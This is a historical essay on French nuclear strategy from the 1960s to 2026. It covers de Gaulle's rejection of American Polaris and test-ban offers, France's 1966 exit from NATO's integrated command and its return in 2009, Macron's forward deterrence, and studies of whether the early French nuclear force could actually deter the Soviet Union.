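In the full speech, de Gaulle also addressed the emergency clause. He conceded that France could in theory take its weapons back, but asked how it could do so in the middle of an atomic war. The multilateral force would depend on shared communications and commands, so withdrawing one part might paralyse the rest when it was needed. France would therefore build its own force and, if necessary, decide for itself to use it.

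### Washington's argument over helping France

De Gaulle refused an offer that went further than many of Kennedy's advisers had wanted. They had been arguing about France since early 1962, and on 16 April Kennedy heard both sides. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of Meeting*, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that France would build a nuclear force with or without American help, and with or without de Gaulle. He expected France to have an effective bomber force by 1965 and thermonuclear missiles by 1970. He was about right on the bombers but too early on the missiles. The first French strategic missiles, deployed in 1971, carried fission warheads, and thermonuclear ones followed only in about 1976.

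McNamara wanted to find out what France would give in return for help. It might spend more on its conventional forces, which were short of money because of the nuclear programme. It might also buy enough from the United States to offset the dollars that American troops spent in France, and cooperate on NATO's nuclear planning. He did not know whether de Gaulle would agree to any of this, but thought it worth asking.

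Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, opposed even exploratory talks with France alone. He thought the Germans would dislike a French bomb built with American help, the Italians would strongly oppose it, and it would get in the way of dealing with Moscow. He also thought cost was the one great barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. If the United States paid part of France's bill, other countries would demand the same when their own programmes became too expensive. Rusk called the 1958 decision to resume nuclear sharing with Britain a mistake, and wanted to reduce that relationship rather than treat France the same way.

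Both men thought nuclear help would not change de Gaulle himself. Kennedy refused to change the policy, remarking that money was the only thing the Americans could be sure of getting from the French. He also doubted that the British government could survive the political consequences of American help to France.

According to the archive's summary of Kohler (1962), *Secretary McNamara's Views on Nuclear Sharing*, McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, thought that missile aid, even without warheads, would help the French warhead programme because France could spend the money it saved on warheads. In September McNamara went further, according to a British record of a conversation on the presidential aeroplane, published by the National Security Archive. He said that applying the British pattern to France would not be a sufficient safeguard. The United States could tolerate independent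 British control because the two countries had basically the same outlook and aims, but it could not assume this about France.

Three months later Kennedy offered France an arrangement very close to Britain's. His advisers' objections remained, but he was giving Britain a new missile at Nassau, and leaving France out would have been an open snub at a bad time, when Britain was trying to enter the Common Market. Offering missiles without warheads was also fairly safe, because France could not use them for years. Kennedy told Alphand that he wanted to help Britain and France while discouraging anyone else from building a nuclear force, and he may well have meant it. Still, the offer looks more like a hurried attempt to limit the damage from Nassau than a settled decision to help France.

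### The test ban offer of 1963

Kennedy tried again that summer, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were close to a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. French designers still needed large tests to develop a hydrogen bomb. According to the State Department's record, Bohlen told Couve in June that any such agreement would have to take account of "the needs of France". He added, speaking personally, that if France gave up technical advances by joining, the United States would discuss what it could do to help.

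In his long *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, Ball argued against an offer, but he first set out the case for one. De Gaulle would sign the treaty only if he received the technology he would otherwise get from testing, and if France went on testing, the Soviet Union might use it as an excuse to leave the treaty. It was also unfair to stop France from perfecting its weapons when the Americans had helped Britain, and they had already accepted the principle of helping France when they offered it the Nassau terms.

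Ball replied that the Soviet Union wanted the treaty and would not abandon it over one French test, and that helping France would encourage China to demand the same help from Moscow. He worried most about Germany. Washington would be asking the Germans to sign a treaty that kept them permanently without nuclear weapons while American scientists worked with the French. He thought Germans became dangerous when they were isolated and had a grievance. Other allies, he argued, would conclude that the best way to handle the Americans and British was "to be beastly to them".

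Above all, Ball did not think a French force was in the American interest. He believed de Gaulle wanted it mainly to defy American policy when the two countries disagreed. Delay and rising costs might eventually push France towards cooperation, while American help would remove that pressure. Ball was the firmest opponent of concessions. McCone (1963), then head of the CIA, described Ball in *Memorandum for the Record* as having "a pretty stiff neck" about de Gaulle.

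If Kennedy insisted on making an offer, Ball wanted it to state openly that France must assign its force to NATO on terms at least as firm as Britain's. Otherwise, he thought, de Gaulle would feel cheated when he discovered the condition. Bohlen also worried about the draft's "fuzziness", which the French might use against the Americans later if the help turned out to be limited, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*.

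Kennedy sent a letter anyway, which the French received on 25 July, the day the negotiators in Moscow initialled the treaty. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, he asked de Gaulle to keep an open mind and said the United States "would be willing to explore alternatives" that might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary. He did not say what the alternatives were or mention NATO. Four days later, de Gaulle said at another press conference that France would not sign.

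Kennedy did not quite give up, and at the start of August he hinted that nuclear help might be possible if France cooperated in NATO's nuclear defence, according to The Press' *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* (1963). He had left this condition out of his letter. On 8 August Ball advised him against a further offer, arguing that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions. France never signed the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

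### Which reason mattered most?

De Gaulle was right that Polaris was of little immediate use to France, but this does not fully explain his refusal. In 1960, when France was even further from having a missile submarine, the French had offered full cooperation in NATO in return for Polaris without warheads, according to the Wilson Center. If the main obstacle in 1963 had been that France lacked what it needed to use Polaris, de Gaulle could have asked for it. Alphand had just reported that American policy might be changing, but de Gaulle refused before finding out whether it was.

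The test ban offer provides a partial check on this explanation. French weapons designers could have immediately used information that replaced testing, even without a submarine, yet de Gaulle turned that down too. The comparison is imperfect because the letter was too vague for France to know what it would get in return for giving up its tests, but he again showed no interest in finding out.

De Gaulle's refusal to integrate French forces explains both decisions better, and it fits what he had been telling the Americans since 1958. The practical difference between his position and Kennedy's was smaller than he made it sound. The submarines would have had French crews and could have followed French orders in a crisis. Ball himself expected de Gaulle to take the force back whenever it suited him. But de Gaulle wanted the Soviet Union to believe that France would act even if its allies did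 not, and publicly assigning French missiles to NATO would have weakened that belief.

De Gaulle also had good reason to distrust the multilateral force. In April 1962 Rusk had told Kennedy that the allies should work through the ways of controlling a NATO missile force and find out "that there is no one but the President". McNamara saw no military need for the force but liked it for political reasons. De Gaulle did not have these minutes, but he had guessed the essential point. He still disliked the project when Hughes (1965), writing for the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported an estimate that German membership could speed de Gaulle's departure from NATO's military arrangements. But the multilateral force was probably not decisive in January 1963, because Kennedy had told Alphand that its details were open and had separated it from France's right to use its own submarines.

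The link between Nassau and de Gaulle's veto of British entry to the Common Market is harder to judge. Tuthill had predicted that a Polaris deal could turn France against British entry, and the veto followed within a month of Nassau. But French resistance was much older, and the British embassy in Paris had been warning for some time that de Gaulle would not accept Britain. On 22 December the ambassador, Pierson Dixon, thought a veto possible, mainly because of what de Gaulle had said at Rambouillet, before the Nassau deal. De Gaulle was also freer to act after winning a parliamentary majority in November.

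Nassau gave de Gaulle a useful argument against British entry into the Common Market. Most of what he said about Britain in *Conférence de presse de Charles de Gaulle* (de Gaulle, 1963) concerned food prices, tariffs and the Commonwealth. But he also said that the Six belonged together because none of them had a special political or military agreement with an outside power, whereas Britain plainly did. He feared that a larger Common Market would become "une Communauté atlantique colossale" (a colossal Atlantic community) under American direction. Nassau gave him the occasion to refuse both Polaris and British entry on the same afternoon, and he seems to have refused them for the same underlying reason.

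At the end of 1963, after a year in Paris, Bohlen wrote in his *Memorandum From the Ambassador to France (Bohlen) to Secretary of State Rusk* that de Gaulle might pick up an item here and there to save France money, but that no conceivable atomic offer would change his policy. The one exception, he wrote, might have been an early American agreement to share atomic secrets with France.

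## Why did France leave NATO's integrated command in 1966?

In 1966 France left NATO's integrated command but stayed in the alliance. It remained a party to the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and it kept its seat on the council where their governments meet. The allies had built the integrated command after signing the treaty, mostly once the Korean War had begun.

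De Gaulle's government relied heavily on the distinction between the alliance and the organisation. In a speech to the National Assembly on 14 April 1966, translated in Fordham University's *France's View of the Atlantic Alliance and NATO, 1966* (1966), the government complained that people used the name NATO for both, perhaps deliberately, and argued that the alliance could last a long time without the organisation.

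### Seven years of smaller withdrawals

France began its withdrawal with the Mediterranean fleet in March 1959. The ships were already under French orders in peacetime, so the decision affected only who would command them in a war. Eisenhower replied by letter on 19 March that he attached the greatest importance to "the fullest and closest cooperation in NATO". In June 1963 de Gaulle also withdrew the Atlantic and Channel fleets, and the next year he recalled French officers from the allied naval staffs. Todd pointed out in *De Gaulle and Nato* (1966) that most French forces were already outside American supervision by March 1966. The main exceptions were two divisions and some air units in West Germany.

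De Gaulle won a second term in December 1965. At a press conference on 21 February 1966, published as *Conférence de presse du général de Gaulle (Paris, 21 février 1966)*, he said that France would keep changing its arrangements with NATO until 4 April 1969, when members could first leave the treaty. He promised to make the changes gradually to avoid suddenly inconveniencing the allies.

Two weeks later, in his *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson* of 7 March, de Gaulle said France would leave the integrated commands and stop placing forces at NATO's disposal. France would also recover the full sovereignty over its territory that he said allied troops and aircraft "impaired". But it would stay in the alliance after 1969 unless East-West relations changed fundamentally, and would fight beside any ally that suffered unprovoked aggression.

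France then sent the other fourteen members a memorandum, printed in de Gaulle and Johnson's *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO* (1966). It announced that the headquarters of the allied supreme command for Europe and the command for central Europe would have to leave France. The American copy also listed the bilateral agreements that France wanted to end, covering air bases, depots, a supply line, a headquarters at Saint-Germain and a fuel pipeline. France said it would have liked to negotiate these changes, but that its partners all wanted to keep the organisation as it was or strengthen it. At the end of March, it announced that French forces in Germany would leave NATO command on 1 July 1966 and that the headquarters and foreign troops had until 1 April 1967 to leave France.

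### De Gaulle's case against integration

De Gaulle's first argument, which he had also made in January 1963, was that Soviet weapons had made the American guarantee uncertain. At the February 1966 press conference, he called American decisions about using the bomb "indéterminées" (undetermined) and said this removed the justification for integration, though not for the alliance.

A change in American strategy had made this uncertainty more obvious. In the 1950s NATO planned to answer any major Soviet attack with nuclear weapons almost immediately. From 1962 McNamara pressed the allies to adopt flexible response, under which NATO would first try to stop a conventional attack with conventional forces. If that failed, it could use a limited number of nuclear weapons, with an all-out strike on the Soviet Union as the last resort. The Americans thought this more believable than a threat to start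 a nuclear war over every attack. The strategy also required larger European armies and a single authority over nuclear weapons, because one ally firing at Moscow on its own would ruin any attempt to keep the war limited. In June 1962 McNamara publicly called small independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He then explained that he had not meant Britain's force, so the criticism applied to France's.

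To de Gaulle, flexible response meant that Europeans would fight on their own soil while an American president decided at each step whether to escalate. His objection was reasonable, but the president had also made the final decision under the old strategy. Flexible response openly gave the president more chances to stop short of using nuclear weapons to save Europe.

According to a story in Prospect's *The way we were*, de Gaulle asked General Lauris Norstad, NATO's American supreme commander until 1963, where the American nuclear weapons in France were. When Norstad said he could not answer, de Gaulle told him that no French leader would ever hear such a reply again.

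His second argument was that American wars elsewhere could spread to France. He named Korea, Cuba and Vietnam, and said that if one of these conflicts escalated, Europe would "automatically" be involved because its strategy within NATO was America's. This overstated the legal position, since the treaty covers only attacks in Europe, North America and the North Atlantic area, and lets each member decide what help to give. René Pleven, a former prime minister, attacked the argument in the National Assembly debate (Pleven, 1966, *Address given by René Pleven to the French National Assembly*). The government's speaker conceded that NATO had not stopped France from fighting in Indochina and Algeria, but said the issue was less France's freedom to act than the risk that others could draw it into actions it opposed.

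The more serious practical danger was that in a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, American air bases and headquarters in France would have been obvious Soviet targets, whether or not France had chosen to fight. Closing them reduced that risk. Taking French divisions out of NATO command did much less to reduce France's risk, since only a French government could have sent them to fight in Asia.

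The third argument was nuclear. De Gaulle said that France was becoming an atomic power by its own means, and that the responsibilities this brought were "inaliénables" (impossible to hand over). The March memorandum was blunter, stating that the very nature of atomic weapons prevented France from integrating them.

### The reply from Washington and the other allies

Johnson sent a short reply the same evening, warning that the decision raised "grave questions" about the relationship between the alliance's responsibilities and its benefits. According to Prospect, John Leddy, the assistant secretary for European affairs, later recalled that officials had leaned towards a reply that would stir up antipathy. Johnson was angry in private, and told Rusk to ask de Gaulle whether he wanted the American war cemeteries moved out of France too. Rusk asked, and said that de Gaulle was embarrassed and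 had no answer.

Johnson's full reply of 22 March was firm but polite. He was puzzled that de Gaulle thought allied troops impaired French sovereignty, since they had come at France's invitation. He had always considered their presence "a wise and far-seeing exercise of French sovereignty". De Gaulle was offering to fight beside his allies if war came, but Johnson's main objection was that deterring a war required commanders, plans and forces that were ready beforehand. He wrote that relying on separate national forces with loosely coordinated plans had "proved disastrous in the past". He ended by saying France's place would be waiting for it.

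The fourteen other members had already declared on 18 March that the integrated organisation was essential and that bilateral arrangements could not replace it. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, explained why in a letter to Johnson on 29 March. NATO committed the United States to defending Europe, and he believed that only an integrated alliance could deter an attack. The alliance had also made West German rearmament tolerable to the rest of Europe. This was a difficulty for de Gaulle, because if every ally had followed his example, West Germany would have had a large army under purely national command, which France had spent the early 1950s trying to prevent.

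None of the other allies followed France. According to *The N.A.T.O. Conference*, a New Zealand editorial in Papers Past on the allied ministers' meeting in Brussels in June 1966, the allies' firmness may have surprised the French, who would have preferred an alliance of national forces coordinated by occasional staff talks.

### What France gave up and what it kept

The Americans moved tens of thousands of troops and family members out of France within a year. NATO's supreme headquarters reopened near Mons, in Belgium, and its central European headquarters at Brunssum, in the Netherlands. The allies also decided to move the council from Paris to Brussels, although France had not asked for this. NATO lost its safest supply route, from the French Atlantic ports to Germany, and had to rely more on ports closer to the likely front.

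France's departure also made it easier for the other NATO members to agree on flexible response. France had blocked an early version of the strategy in 1963. By December 1967 France no longer took part in military planning, and the other fourteen members adopted the strategy without it.

France also lost its access to American nuclear warheads. De Gaulle had refused to allow them in France without French control, but he had tolerated American custody of warheads for French forces in Germany. These included bombs for fighter-bombers and warheads for Honest John rockets and anti-aircraft missiles. The warheads were for forces assigned to NATO, so Washington withdrew them when the assignment ended. France had no short-range nuclear weapons of its own until the early 1970s.

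French troops stayed in Germany, but they were no longer part of an allied command, so France and West Germany had to settle their status again in December 1966. In August 1967 General Charles Ailleret, who had run the first French nuclear test and now headed the armed forces staff, reached an agreement with General Lyman Lemnitzer, Norstad's successor. It set out how the French forces in Germany could join an allied defence, mainly as a reserve, if the French government decided to fight. Further agreements in the 1970s extended the plans to more of the French army. France also stayed connected to NATO's air defence radars, which would have given it warning of an attack.

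These agreements make the break look smaller than it did in 1966. NATO's commanders could plan for French help but not count on it, which was roughly what de Gaulle wanted. But Johnson's objection still applied, because French forces might have arrived late or not at all, and the Soviet Union knew this too.

### How far did nuclear exclusion matter?

France did not have to leave the integrated command to keep control of its nuclear bombers, which weakens the nuclear argument for leaving. It had put its first Mirage IVs on alert in 1964 but had never assigned them to NATO. In April, the government's speaker stressed that the integrated commands would take over mainly "conventional" forces in a war. Britain also remained in the integrated command while having its own bomb and the right to use it alone in an emergency, which counts against the claim that a nuclear power could not accept integration.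 De Gaulle would have answered that Britain was not truly independent, but that objection concerns sovereignty rather than the nature of atomic weapons.

De Gaulle opposed military integration well before 1966. In November 1959, three months before the first French nuclear test, he told officers at the École militaire in Paris that France's defence must be French and that integration had had its day, and he called for a force de frappe. He also insisted on French independence where nuclear weapons were not involved. From July 1965 to January 1966, France boycotted meetings of the European Economic Community's council of ministers, largely because he would not let a majority of other members outvote France on important matters. The United States was not a member of the Community and had not refused France anything there.

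Exclusion still contributed in two ways. De Gaulle had demanded a share in nuclear decisions in 1958, and the refusal gave him a grievance and an excuse. Because of its exclusion, France had also built its bombers' weapons without American conditions. If it had accepted Polaris on terms like Britain's, it would probably have had to assign nuclear forces to NATO, and leaving would have put American supplies at risk. By 1966 the United States had little nuclear help left to withdraw, apart from the warheads in Germany.

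A more generous American policy might therefore have delayed the withdrawal or made it less complete, but probably would not have prevented it while de Gaulle was president. He objected to foreign command and foreign bases as such, and neither the 1958 law nor the Nassau offer would have removed them.

### The return to the command in 2009

After the Cold War, France sent troops on NATO operations in the Balkans and later in Afghanistan. In the mid-1990s it returned to the Military Committee, where the allies' military chiefs meet. President Jacques Chirac tried to negotiate a full return, but the talks failed, partly because the United States would not give a European officer the southern command at Naples.

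Sarkozy (2009) argued in *President Sarkozy speech on France, European Defence and NATO, 11 March 2009* that France should rejoin the integrated command because French soldiers were risking their lives in NATO operations that France had too little say in planning. He promised that France would keep its nuclear force independent, decide for itself whether to join an operation, and not permanently place troops under NATO command in peacetime. France rejoined that April, and a French general took over one of NATO's two strategic commands, in Norfolk, Virginia.

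Sarkozy kept France out of the Nuclear Planning Group. The allies had created it in December 1966, a few months after de Gaulle's withdrawal, so that non-nuclear members could discuss how NATO might use nuclear weapons. The group gave them information and some influence, but no vote over American weapons. France is the only ally outside it. The French defence ministry's June 2026 brochure, *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, confirms that France takes no part in the alliance's nuclear planning, though it joins in work on nuclear policy.

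| | After 1967 | Since 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty and council | Member | Member |
| Integrated command | Outside, with agreements for wartime cooperation | Inside |
| Military Committee | Outside, with a liaison mission | Inside, after returning in the 1990s |
| Nuclear Planning Group | Outside | Outside |
| Decision to use French nuclear weapons | French president alone | French president alone |

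### Macron's forward deterrence

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron spoke at Île Longue, France's missile submarine base in Brittany. The war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection had made other Europeans more interested in the French force. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), Macron announced two changes.

The first was a larger arsenal. France had kept its stock below 300 warheads since 2008, about half its Cold War maximum, according to the Ministère des Armées. Macron ordered an increase, the first since 1992 according to *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. He argued that France had to be able to get through improved missile defences and face several adversaries acting together. France will no longer publish the size of its arsenal. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire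 française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, accepts that secrecy may make an adversary less certain, but thinks France has given up a useful standard of openness as other arsenals become more opaque.

The second change was "dissuasion avancée", or forward deterrence. European partners can take part in French nuclear exercises and support French nuclear missions with their conventional forces. France may also temporarily send parts of its strategic air force to their territory, which would make the aircraft harder to destroy and show an adversary that France was involved. Macron named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as partners, and Norway had joined them by June.

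Macron said France would not share "la décision ultime" (the final decision), or the planning or execution of a strike. France alone would define its vital interests, which have a European dimension but no published limits. He also ruled out a guarantee in the strict sense, because a rigid promise would lower the threshold for nuclear war and make France more predictable. He rejected graduated nuclear retaliation, so France still does not accept one of the main ideas behind flexible response. France would keep the option of a single nuclear warning shot.

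Macron's terms are less generous in one respect than those de Gaulle turned down. In 1959 Eisenhower offered France a veto over the use of any American warheads stored on French soil, but Macron offered no such veto to countries that receive French nuclear aircraft. Those countries can presumably refuse the aircraft, and France is not asking for permanent bases. Fayet points out that some newspapers wrongly reported that France would station nuclear weapons abroad, when the plan allows only temporary deployments.

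The partners can accept these limits partly because they are keeping American protection. Macron presented forward deterrence as an addition to NATO's nuclear mission, and Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands already host American nuclear weapons. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, called a larger European contribution "appropriate and reasonable" but doubted that France could provide a nuclear umbrella, because it had built its force to defend itself. Fayet thinks Colby was judging the French force by the American model of extended deterrence. France does not promise to defend its allies' interests as such, but holds that a threat to their survival could also threaten its own. Allies might still reasonably ask what would happen if a French president decided that a threat to them did not threaten France, much as de Gaulle asked about American presidents.

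French domestic politics could also affect the plan. Before the speech, some politicians accused Macron of preparing to share control of France's nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the conservative Républicains said the speech had reassured them on the essentials, and Marine Le Pen's Rassemblement national accepted the main principles but called the initiative unclear. The new president who takes office in 2027 could end the cooperation as easily as Macron began it.

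The partners have already started exercising together. By July, Germany had temporarily hosted a nuclear-capable French Rafale fighter at Nörvenich, near Cologne (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*). In October, British Typhoons escorted Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike for the first time. An analyst called this a revolution for a force that had operated entirely alone since the 1960s (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*). From 16 to 18 November, Rafales and a tanker trained with Swedish Gripen fighters in northern Sweden, in the two countries' first exercise under forward deterrence, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur*. The exercise used no actual nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*).

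## How independent was the French force, and what did it cost?

When France left NATO's integrated command in 1966, its Mirage IV nuclear bombers had been on alert for two years. The aircraft and their bombs were French, and only the French president could order an attack. But to reach their Soviet targets, the bombers had to refuel in the air from tankers France had bought from the United States.

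France planned to follow the bombers with land-based missiles and then submarines. In *The Force de Frappe*, Patterson (1966), an American air force officer, expected France to deploy 50 to 100 land-based missiles from 1968. France deployed 18, starting in 1971.

| Weapon | In service from | Early size | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage IV bomber | 1964 | 36 front-line aircraft | Plutonium bomb of 50 to 60 kilotons |
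| S2 missile, on the Plateau d'Albion in Provence | 1971 | 18, in underground silos | Fission |
| Missile submarine | End of 1971, with the first patrol in 1972 | Three by 1974, with 16 missiles each | Fission; thermonuclear from about 1976 |
| Pluton short-range missile | 1974 | Army regiments | Fission |

France scrapped its land-based missiles in the 1990s and now relies on submarines and aircraft. *French nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated the French stockpile at about 290 warheads, before Macron ordered an increase.

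### How much damage was enough?

France could not match the Soviet arsenal and did not try to. Its doctrine, "dissuasion du faible au fort" (deterrence of the strong by the weak), held that a smaller force could protect France because an aggressor weighs the damage he would suffer against the value of what he would win, and France was a smaller prize than the United States. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion* (1964), the Soviet Union might accept the loss of twenty million people and a third of its industry to annihilate the United States, but hardly to get rid of France.

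The best-known advocate of this idea was Pierre Gallois, a retired air force general who worked for Dassault, the maker of the Mirage IV. According to Patterson, Gallois argued as early as 1954 that the ability to destroy 20 Soviet cities would be enough. The French aimed at cities because they saw little point in attacking missile sites with so few weapons and thought the most dreadful reprisal would deter best.

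De Gaulle set the requirement much higher, though not consistently. *Unfit for purpose* (Pelopidas and Philippe, 2021), a critical study of the early force, collects his remarks to ministers in 1962 and 1963. He spoke of killing a quarter or half of the Russian population, or as many Russians as there were French people. By the population figures of the time, that meant 30 to 60 million people.

The argument also required a president willing to order the attack even though the Soviet reply would destroy France. Perrin, the CEA's scientific head, warned de Gaulle in July 1959 that using the weapons against Soviet cities would amount to "national suicide". He thought having a few would bring diplomatic prestige but also a dangerous illusion of strength.

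French leaders also saw another use for the force, which they mostly discussed in private. In May 1962 Alphand wrote to Couve de Murville that the force was mainly meant to trigger the use of American weapons without consulting the Americans. A year later de Gaulle noted that a French strike might bring in the United States, whose weapons he called the only really effective defence of continental Europe. He told Peyrefitte that the French force was "the starter". In 1959 he had asked Eisenhower for a veto over starting nuclear war anywhere in the world. A French force might now allow France to start a nuclear war that the United States would have to finish. If this was the main purpose, France could order the force's use independently but relied on the American arsenal for most of its effect.

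### The bombers and the American tankers

Pelopidas and Philippe found that in April 1959 the air force's chief of staff assumed a joint attack with the United States and Britain on 20 Soviet cities. France would be responsible for two of them, which would take about 40 bombers. To attack alone it would need at least 316, which he did not think credible. France eventually built 40 bombs and kept 36 aircraft in its front-line squadrons, so its independent force was about the size he had assumed for a joint attack in which allies would cover the other 18 cities.

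Dassault was then developing a larger bomber, the Mirage IVB, which had a much longer range but would probably have needed American engines. Guillaumat, the armed forces minister, cancelled it that August because of the cost, the technical risk and the difficulty of getting the engines. Gallois later said that de Gaulle would not accept American engines. France settled for the smaller Mirage IVA, but the planners soon realised that it could not reach its targets without refuelling. In July 1962 Pierre Messmer, Guillaumat's successor, asked McNamara for tankers. The United States sold France twelve Boeing KC-135s, and the French bombers depended on them to reach their targets.

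Even with refuelling from tankers, the bomber could not have reached Moscow, by Pelopidas and Philippe's figures. They put the distance from Cambrai, in northern France, at about 2,650 kilometres by the northern route that the air force had mapped. Refuelling added only about 500 kilometres to the bomber's range, leaving some 2,150 to fly after it left the tanker. It could cover about 1,400 kilometres if it flew half the way at supersonic speed, and about 2,000 at the lowest fuel consumption they give, for subsonic flight at high altitude all the way. The bomber would not have come back in any case. A year after it entered service, better Soviet anti-aircraft missiles forced crews to plan on attacking at low altitude, which halved the range.

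France owned and flew the tankers, so Washington could not have stopped a particular mission, though it could presumably have made spare parts hard to get. The need to refuel stopped one mission launched by mistake from the Orange air base. During a drill, a faulty display led a Mirage IV crew to believe their mission was real, and they took off with a nuclear bomb. They ignored attempts to recall them, as their orders required, and turned back after they reached the refuelling point and found no tanker. De Gaulle's military staff did not tell him about the incident.

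Other parts of the force relied more on British and American help than they appeared to. The Mirage IV had a British navigation radar and American long-range radios, and an American military aid programme had paid for some of its electronic defences. The S2 missile's guidance system depended on American patents and know-how. In 1974 American intelligence gave French planners the exact positions of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, including some they had not known about.

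### Could the early force have deterred the Soviet Union?

Pelopidas and Philippe asked whether France had settled its strategy before choosing its weapons, whether the weapons suited the strategy, and whether foreign governments believed in them. They used 1,300 pages of the French admiral Marcel Duval's interviews with participants in the programme, along with French official and private papers and British and American intelligence reports. They also calculated ranges and casualties themselves. Philippe had worked as a safety engineer on French strategic weapons.

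France began developing its bomber well before anyone had worked out a nuclear doctrine. Dassault received the contract for the prototype in April 1957, a year before Gaillard ordered preparations for a nuclear test. In November 1961, when the government had already ordered 50 bombers, General André Puget told the prime minister that none of the chiefs of staff had made a worthwhile study of which weapons the force needed. Puget thought the Mirage IV had no deterrent value for France by itself, though it would be a trump card in dealing with the allies.

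The casualty estimates were far below what de Gaulle had in mind. A 50-kiloton bomb on a large Soviet city would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people. If all 36 bombers had got through and each had killed 130,000 people, the highest estimate, the total would have been under five million.

France's nuclear bombers probably would not have taken off in time to escape a Soviet surprise attack. Only nine were ready to take off at any moment, and France had no system to warn it of incoming missiles. In 1972 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that such an attack would very probably destroy all 18 missile silos, and that the bombers' chances were very poor even if France had dispersed them. The committee concluded that the force made sense only if France struck first, and it could hardly imagine France doing so. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev evidently agreed. When President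 Georges Pompidou visited the Soviet missile command in 1970, Brezhnev invited him to turn a launch key and then, to Pompidou's displeasure, told him, "You have just destroyed France."

Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that France had no credible deterrent before 1974, when its third missile submarine entered service, and perhaps not even then. France needed two submarines available at all times to keep one always on patrol, and it did not reach that number until August 1976. In La Vie des idées (2023), Pelopidas moved the date to 1979 at the earliest.

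Defenders of the programme give it much more credit. The historians Dominique Mongin and Maurice Vaïsse answered the study in the same journal in 2023. Vaïsse had earlier written, with Jean Doise, that the force was a reality by 1969, though it had only just become operational. Mongin, in the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle proceedings, attributes its success to continuity in its doctrine and in the organisation that carried it out. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought in 1962 that the planned force could only be a danger to everyone, including the French, but in 1988 he called it a remarkable achievement, comparable by 1969 to Britain's.

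The critics have the stronger argument about the bombers. Organisational continuity did not help the aircraft reach Moscow, and Gallois himself insisted that a deterrent has to survive a first attack. Even Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst who is much more favourable to the force, has described the early years as "a program without a strategy". But the range calculation concerns Moscow, and other cities on the 1959 list, such as Riga, Minsk and Kaliningrad, were several hundred kilometres closer. The casualty comparison judges the force against some loose remarks de Gaulle made after cabinet meetings, whereas Gallois required only enough damage to outweigh the gains from attacking France. The evidence about Soviet opinion is also thin, consisting mostly of an embassy report, some published commentary and the story about Brezhnev. Soviet leaders may have dismissed the French force and still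 preferred not to test it.

### What the United States refused to sell

On 20 April 1964, a few months before the first bombers went on alert, President Johnson ordered his government not to help France with nuclear warheads or strategic delivery systems. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) covered information, equipment, joint research and exchanges between private companies, whether directly or through third parties. Officials were to block anything likely to identify the United States as a major supplier or to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French programme. The order left open the possibility of helping countries that accepted the Nassau terms, which de Gaulle had already refused.

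The ban was not meant to be total. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk*, Rusk reminded Bundy that officials should be just as careful to avoid denying France things that would not help its strategic force. The tankers plainly did help that force, but Washington had agreed to sell them before the order.

The main dispute was over large computers. Weapon designers use them to simulate explosions, and the best ones were American. In letters exchanged in the 1960s, Henry Fowler, the American treasury secretary, told Debré, by then finance minister, that France could not have advanced American computers for weapons design. Fowler cited American policy and the 1963 test ban treaty, which forbids its members to help with nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The French government reacted to the computer restrictions in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a national computer industry.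 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reviewed the restrictions for Kissinger in 1975, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, and thought the treaty gave little basis for them.

The ban probably did not delay the hydrogen bomb much. The CEA's design laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, one of the fastest of its day. Billaud, who directed Limeil until 1966, and Journé write in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (2008) that the designers had enough computing power but lacked the right idea.

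### The hydrogen bomb and the British hint

France exploded its first hydrogen bomb in the Pacific on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first nuclear test. The United States had taken a little over seven years, the Soviet Union and Britain between four and five, and China less than three.

Billaud and Journé blame the French government for most of the delay. The defence ministry refused to pay for thermonuclear research because it wanted simpler warheads quickly and worried about the cost. De Gaulle accepted this in 1963, when he chose a large fission warhead for the submarines, but in 1966 he lost patience and set a deadline of 1968. Peyrefitte, now the minister responsible for atomic research, put so much pressure on the CEA that several directors lost their posts, starting with Billaud. Billaud had reason to blame ministers, but the budgets and programme laws support his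 account.

In April 1967 Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, set out the solution in a short note. His superiors did little with it. When the designers met in Burgundy early that September, they scheduled his idea as one of three designs to test the following year, but nobody recognised its importance.

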